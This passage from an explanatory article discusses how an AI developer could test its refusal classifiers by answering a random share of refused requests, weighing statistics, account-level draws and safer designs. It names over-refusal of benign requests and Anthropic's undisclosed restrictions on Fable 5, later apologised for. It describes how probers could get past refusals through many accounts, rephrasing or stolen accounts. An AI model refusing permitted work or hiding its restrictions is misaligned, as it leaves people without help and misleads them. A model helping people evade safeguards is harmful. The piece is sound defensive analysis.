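That is 2.3% of the 80,000, which gives a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The 60 middling requests account for 96% of the variance. If reviewers changed their decision on one of them, the estimate would move by 0.6 points, compared with 0.06 points for a borderline request.

This margin assumes that the developer multiplies the benign share in each tier by the tier's known size. Adding up the weights gives the same total here because the draw selected exactly the expected number of requests. Another draw might have selected 50 or 70 middling requests, and a plain sum of weights would rise or fall with that number. Because of this extra variation, the plain sum would have a margin of 8.8 points, twice as wide.

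The trial provides no information about the 20,000 excluded requests. False positives would make up 68.5% of all refusals if none of those requests were benign and 88.5% if all of them were. A developer that reports the 86% figure has to state that it applies only to the two tiers in the draw.

Raising the middling tier's acceptance probability to 0.01 would bring in about 300 requests and cut the overall margin to 2.1 points. But the developer would have to serve 240 more requests, about 72 of which would break the policy. The developer can get most of the improvement more safely because reviewers label each request twice.

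Suppose that before delivery they had judged 960 of the borderline requests and 45 of the middling ones benign. The later conversation then changed their minds about 10 of the first group and 3 of the second. For example, someone who asked how to test a server's encryption might have gone on to mention that the server belonged to an ex-employer. After weighting, these changes represent 10 × 50 + 3 × 500 = 2,000 requests. Reading alone would have given an estimate of 88%, and the only effect of serving the requests was to lower it by 2.5 points.

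The developer can therefore have reviewers read another 1,500 middling requests without serving them, and use the 60 served ones only to estimate how often the later conversation changes a label. With the numbers above, this method, called double sampling, reduces the margin from 4.4 points to about 2.4 without serving any more requests. If the later conversation hardly ever changed a label, the developer could stop serving requests and rely on expert review.

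Moving the threshold would have quite different effects in the two tiers. Answering the whole borderline tier would let through an estimated 47,500 benign requests and 2,500 that break the policy, a ratio of 19 to 1. Answering the middling tier as well would add 21,000 benign requests and 9,000 that break it, a ratio of just over 2 to 1, though the 9,000 could plausibly be anything from 5,500 to 12,500. The average of 86% benign across both tiers hides this difference, so the developer should decide tier by tier and choose the lowest acceptable ratio before it sees the results.

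The developer should also look at the 50 borderline requests that broke the policy. If 40 of them concerned one topic, it could keep blocking that topic and answer the rest. A request that breaks the policy may still have received a harmless answer, so the developer should check the output labels too.

### One draw per account

Stripe's single draw per checkout session would be too narrow for an AI developer, because a user can start a new conversation in seconds. With a fresh 2% draw for every request, the chance that someone who tries 50 times gets through at least once is

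1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

With one draw per account, it stays at 2% however often they rephrase the question.

The developer can select accounts for the trial without storing a list of them. It combines each account's identifier with a secret key and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The developer then scales the number to lie between 0 and 1. Accounts with numbers below 0.02 get answers to borderline requests, and those below 0.002 also get answers to middling requests. Users cannot work out their own number without the key.

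Many people use a model through another company's app, where thousands of users may share one developer account. A random draw by account would admit all of them or none. OpenAI asks such companies to send a stable identifier for each end user with every request, preferably a hash of the user's email address or internal ID to avoid sending personal information. A draw could use this identifier, but it is optional, and the company has to pass the same value separately in each API and session. The model's developer would therefore have to exclude apps that don't send it reliably.

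Selecting accounts at random has its own problem, because a selected account would get every eligible request answered throughout the trial, and its owner could use it heavily or sell it. The developer could limit each account to its first eligible conversation, but the results would then describe first refusals rather than refusals in general, and would give people who are refused every day the same weight as people who are refused once.

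Without such a limit, the developer has to allow for similar requests from the same person. Suppose the 1,060 served requests came from accounts with three requests each, and the labels within an account had a correlation of 0.5. Three requests would then give as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and the margin would grow from 4.4 points to 6.3.

### Multiple accounts and probing

Someone who opens 50 accounts has the same 64% chance of getting a borderline request answered as someone with 50 separate draws. With five accounts, the chance is about 10%. For an even chance, a person would need 35 accounts in the borderline tier and 347 in the middling tier. The protection therefore depends entirely on how hard it is to open another account, and the excluded tier must never rely on this protection.

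Probers would also know at once whether they had succeeded. In Anthropic's apps, for example, they would not see the notice about the switch to Opus. Removing that notice for everyone to frustrate probers would mislead ordinary users.

Multiple accounts make the trial's results less reliable, as well as making the trial less secure. If two of the 60 middling requests came from one person with many accounts, that person would represent 1,000 of the tier's 30,000 requests, but the developer would think the two requests came from different people. The weighted estimate for requests would still be right on average, but its true margin of error would be wider than the calculated one.

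The simplest precaution is to admit only accounts that have a payment history and were opened at least, say, three months before the developer announced the trial. This stops people from opening accounts to enter the draw. It also leaves out new customers, whose refused requests may differ from those of established customers.

Developers already have several ways to discourage probing. OpenAI checks requests to GPT-5 for risk, and a company whose requests repeatedly reach a high level gets an error and a warning email. If such requests continue past a set time, usually seven days, the company loses access to the model. For an individual user, OpenAI may first hold back an answer while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident that the user has violated its policies, it blocks their identifier, and it cannot currently reverse the block. It tells companies to prevent blocked users from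 opening new accounts, since a block achieves little otherwise.

Anthropic may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies. A trial has to exclude these users or record which filter applied to them, because a request close to the threshold under one filter may not be close to it under another.

To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier AI development classifiers block before any output. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), 50 refused prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost about 50 cents, and a million would cost $10,000. The charge would therefore deter large automated attacks but hardly affect someone rephrasing one question. It does not apply to requests that the cybersecurity classifier blocks before any output, which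 include routine debugging, the most realistic candidate for the borderline tier.

### Designs that risk less

A lender that is unsure about an applicant can offer a small loan first, then a larger one if they repay it. This limits the loss, but a fraudster may repay the small loan to get the large one. An AI developer has several similar options, each with its own blind spot.

| Design | What the developer can label | Whom or what the results fail to represent |
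|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | The partial answer, and what the user asks next | People who leave, and those who would reveal more only after a full answer |
| Weaker model | The weaker model's answer, and the rest of the conversation | The stronger model's answers, and users who turn switching off |
| Verified professionals | Full answers, real projects and some consequences | Students, hobbyists and anyone who would fail or avoid the checks |
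| Staged release of a new threshold | Full answers and later messages for newly allowed requests | Requests that the new threshold still blocks, and users who join or adapt later |

A partial answer gives general information but leaves out details someone could act on. It is easy to offer because users dislike it less than a refusal. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, partial answers reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, although participants still preferred full answers.

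A user's response to a partial answer can be evidence of their intent. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for code that exploits a published vulnerability. The standard model may decline and instead offer a tool for checking which versions are affected, along with rules for detecting attacks. Someone protecting their own systems might take the tool and ask how to install it. An attacker has little use for it, but a careful one could take it anyway and ask for more later, as with the small loan. Uppaal and colleagues found that general answers to ambiguous requests can also be unsafe, so reviewers would have to check the partial answers too.

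Zheng and colleagues tested partial answers that are deliberately vague and never state that anything is missing, and a developer should be wary of copying them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with restrictions on frontier AI development and did not tell users when a restriction was applied. It estimated that the restrictions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company later made them visible and apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". A partial answer that openly states its limits avoids hiding them from users, though users may react to it differently than to a vague one.

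Anthropic already collects the conversations needed for the weaker-model design. After a fallback in its apps, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Reviewers could read these conversations to see what people ask after they get an answer, without running a lottery or having Fable answer more requests. This would be a sensible first step for any developer with a similar fallback, because it might show how often a second message changes the policy label.

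The sample still has gaps because some users turn off automatic switching, others switch back to Fable, and Opus's own safeguards block some of the same requests. Opus's answer also can't show whether Fable's would have been dangerous. The blocks exist mainly because Fable can do things that Opus cannot, so a harmless conversation with Opus is weaker evidence the more a request depends on Fable's extra ability.

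Verified professionals can get full answers. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it exempted some users from certain classifiers after manually checking whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected information. By late 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists and security teams could apply through two separate programmes. OpenAI's cybersecurity scheme has three levels: the standard model, fewer classifier refusals for verified defenders, and a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a smaller group. In OpenAI's example, the verified defender gets exploit code that the standard model withholds, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber will run the exploit against a live server.

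This design comes closest to providing consequence labels. The developer knows who the users are, can ask what they did with an answer, and may be able to check their account with their employer. If more qualified people apply than the programme can take, the developer could admit some by lottery and compare their work with that of the people still waiting. That would measure the benefit of full answers, which is otherwise hard to estimate.

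But the checks remove the people the developer is most worried about. Even if 99% of verified users' requests for exploit code turned out to be harmless, the same request from an unverified user could still be far more dangerous. Judging unverified users by these results would be like a lender judging rejected applicants by customers who had provided a guarantor.

Stolen accounts are an attacker's main way into such a programme. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individual users of its most permissive cybersecurity models to turn on stronger account security. It can withdraw an individual's approval if their account has no qualifying hardware key (a small physical device for logging in), and the person may then have to verify their identity again. Such requirements would also make it expensive to enter 35 accounts in a random draw.

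### Releasing a new threshold in stages

A staged release gives some users a new threshold before others. The developer could apply it to a random 5% of accounts and review the newly allowed requests. If the results are good, the developer could expand it to 20% and then to everyone. As in the lottery, chance determines who gets an answer. But the developer has to be ready to give everyone the new threshold, so this design suits changes that expert review already supports.

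Changes to Fable 5 have accidentally come close to such an experiment. Anthropic's narrower biology classifier reached its own apps and platform on 6 August 2026, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and other cloud services to follow. The cloud customers could have served as a comparison group while they waited, but they were not chosen at random. A company using Amazon's cloud may ask quite different biology questions from someone using a phone app. Anthropic could partly allow for that by comparing how much each group's later behaviour changed, but only if both groups would have changed equally without the new classifier. Choosing accounts at random would remove the need for that assumption.

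Tightening a classifier can also help label refused requests, because the model answered similar requests before the change. After Anthropic introduced the cybersecurity classifier that flagged more benign coding requests in July 2026, it could in principle have checked how earlier requests of the same kind had turned out. That evidence would have been available only until the 30-day deletion date, so before tightening a classifier, a developer should save a random sample of the conversations that the stricter version would refuse.

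Even a fixed threshold allows a useful comparison between requests that score just below it and those that score just above it. The first group is answered and the second is refused, although the requests may be almost identical. Horta Ribeiro (2022) used this method, called a regression discontinuity design, on 412 million Facebook comments in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*. The study's design was "fuzzy", meaning that crossing the threshold changed the chance of intervention but did not make it certain.

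In threads of 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by other participants. The person whose comment was deleted commented less and broke fewer rules, and the drop in rule-breaking lasted longer than the drop in commenting. Hiding a comment had small effects that could have been due to chance.

In the same way, an AI developer could compare users on either side of its threshold to find out whether a refusal reduces later misuse or just drives people away. It could also label the answered requests just below the threshold to estimate the labels of the refused requests just above it. Neither method covers requests far beyond the threshold, and both fail if attackers learn to adjust their requests to score just below it.

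The Facebook result is also a reason to expand slowly after a successful trial. If refusals discourage misuse, people may behave worse once they know the classifier has become more lenient. A trial that answers 2% of borderline requests measures behaviour while nearly everyone still expects a refusal. The number of policy-breaking requests, 2,500 in the invented case, could therefore increase once the whole tier gets answers.

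### Signs that a trial has gone wrong

Some of the following signs call for an immediate stop, while others mean that the results are unreliable.

- A reviewer finds a request from an excluded topic among those already served. The developer should stop serving at once and find out how it got past the sorting and the check before delivery.
- Someone links a served answer to actual harm. One credible report is enough to stop, since most harm never reaches the developer.
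- The number served is far from the plan. With 50,000 borderline requests from separate accounts and a probability of 0.02, the total should fall between about 940 and 1,060 in 95% of trials. A total of 1,200 would mean that the draw is faulty or that some people are getting more than one chance.
- Refused users retry more often after the announcement, or the number of new accounts jumps. Either could mean that people are trying to enter the draw.
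- Several selected accounts share a payment card, a device or nearly identical prompts, which suggests that they belong to one person.
- Staff or the model turn down many of the selected requests. The served requests are then no longer a random sample, as happened with the South African loans.
- Reviewers disagree more as the trial goes on, or have not finished when the 30-day deletion date arrives. Dropping the unfinished cases would probably remove the longest and most difficult conversations.
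- The mix of requests changes halfway through, so that an estimate from the first two weeks no longer describes the last two. Automatic detectors can help to spot this but also raise false alarms. In tests on four safety classifiers, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports an alarm after 91.5% of real shifts and in 5.6% of comparison runs without one. A developer that watched 20 topics with such a detector should expect about one false alarm even if nothing had changed.
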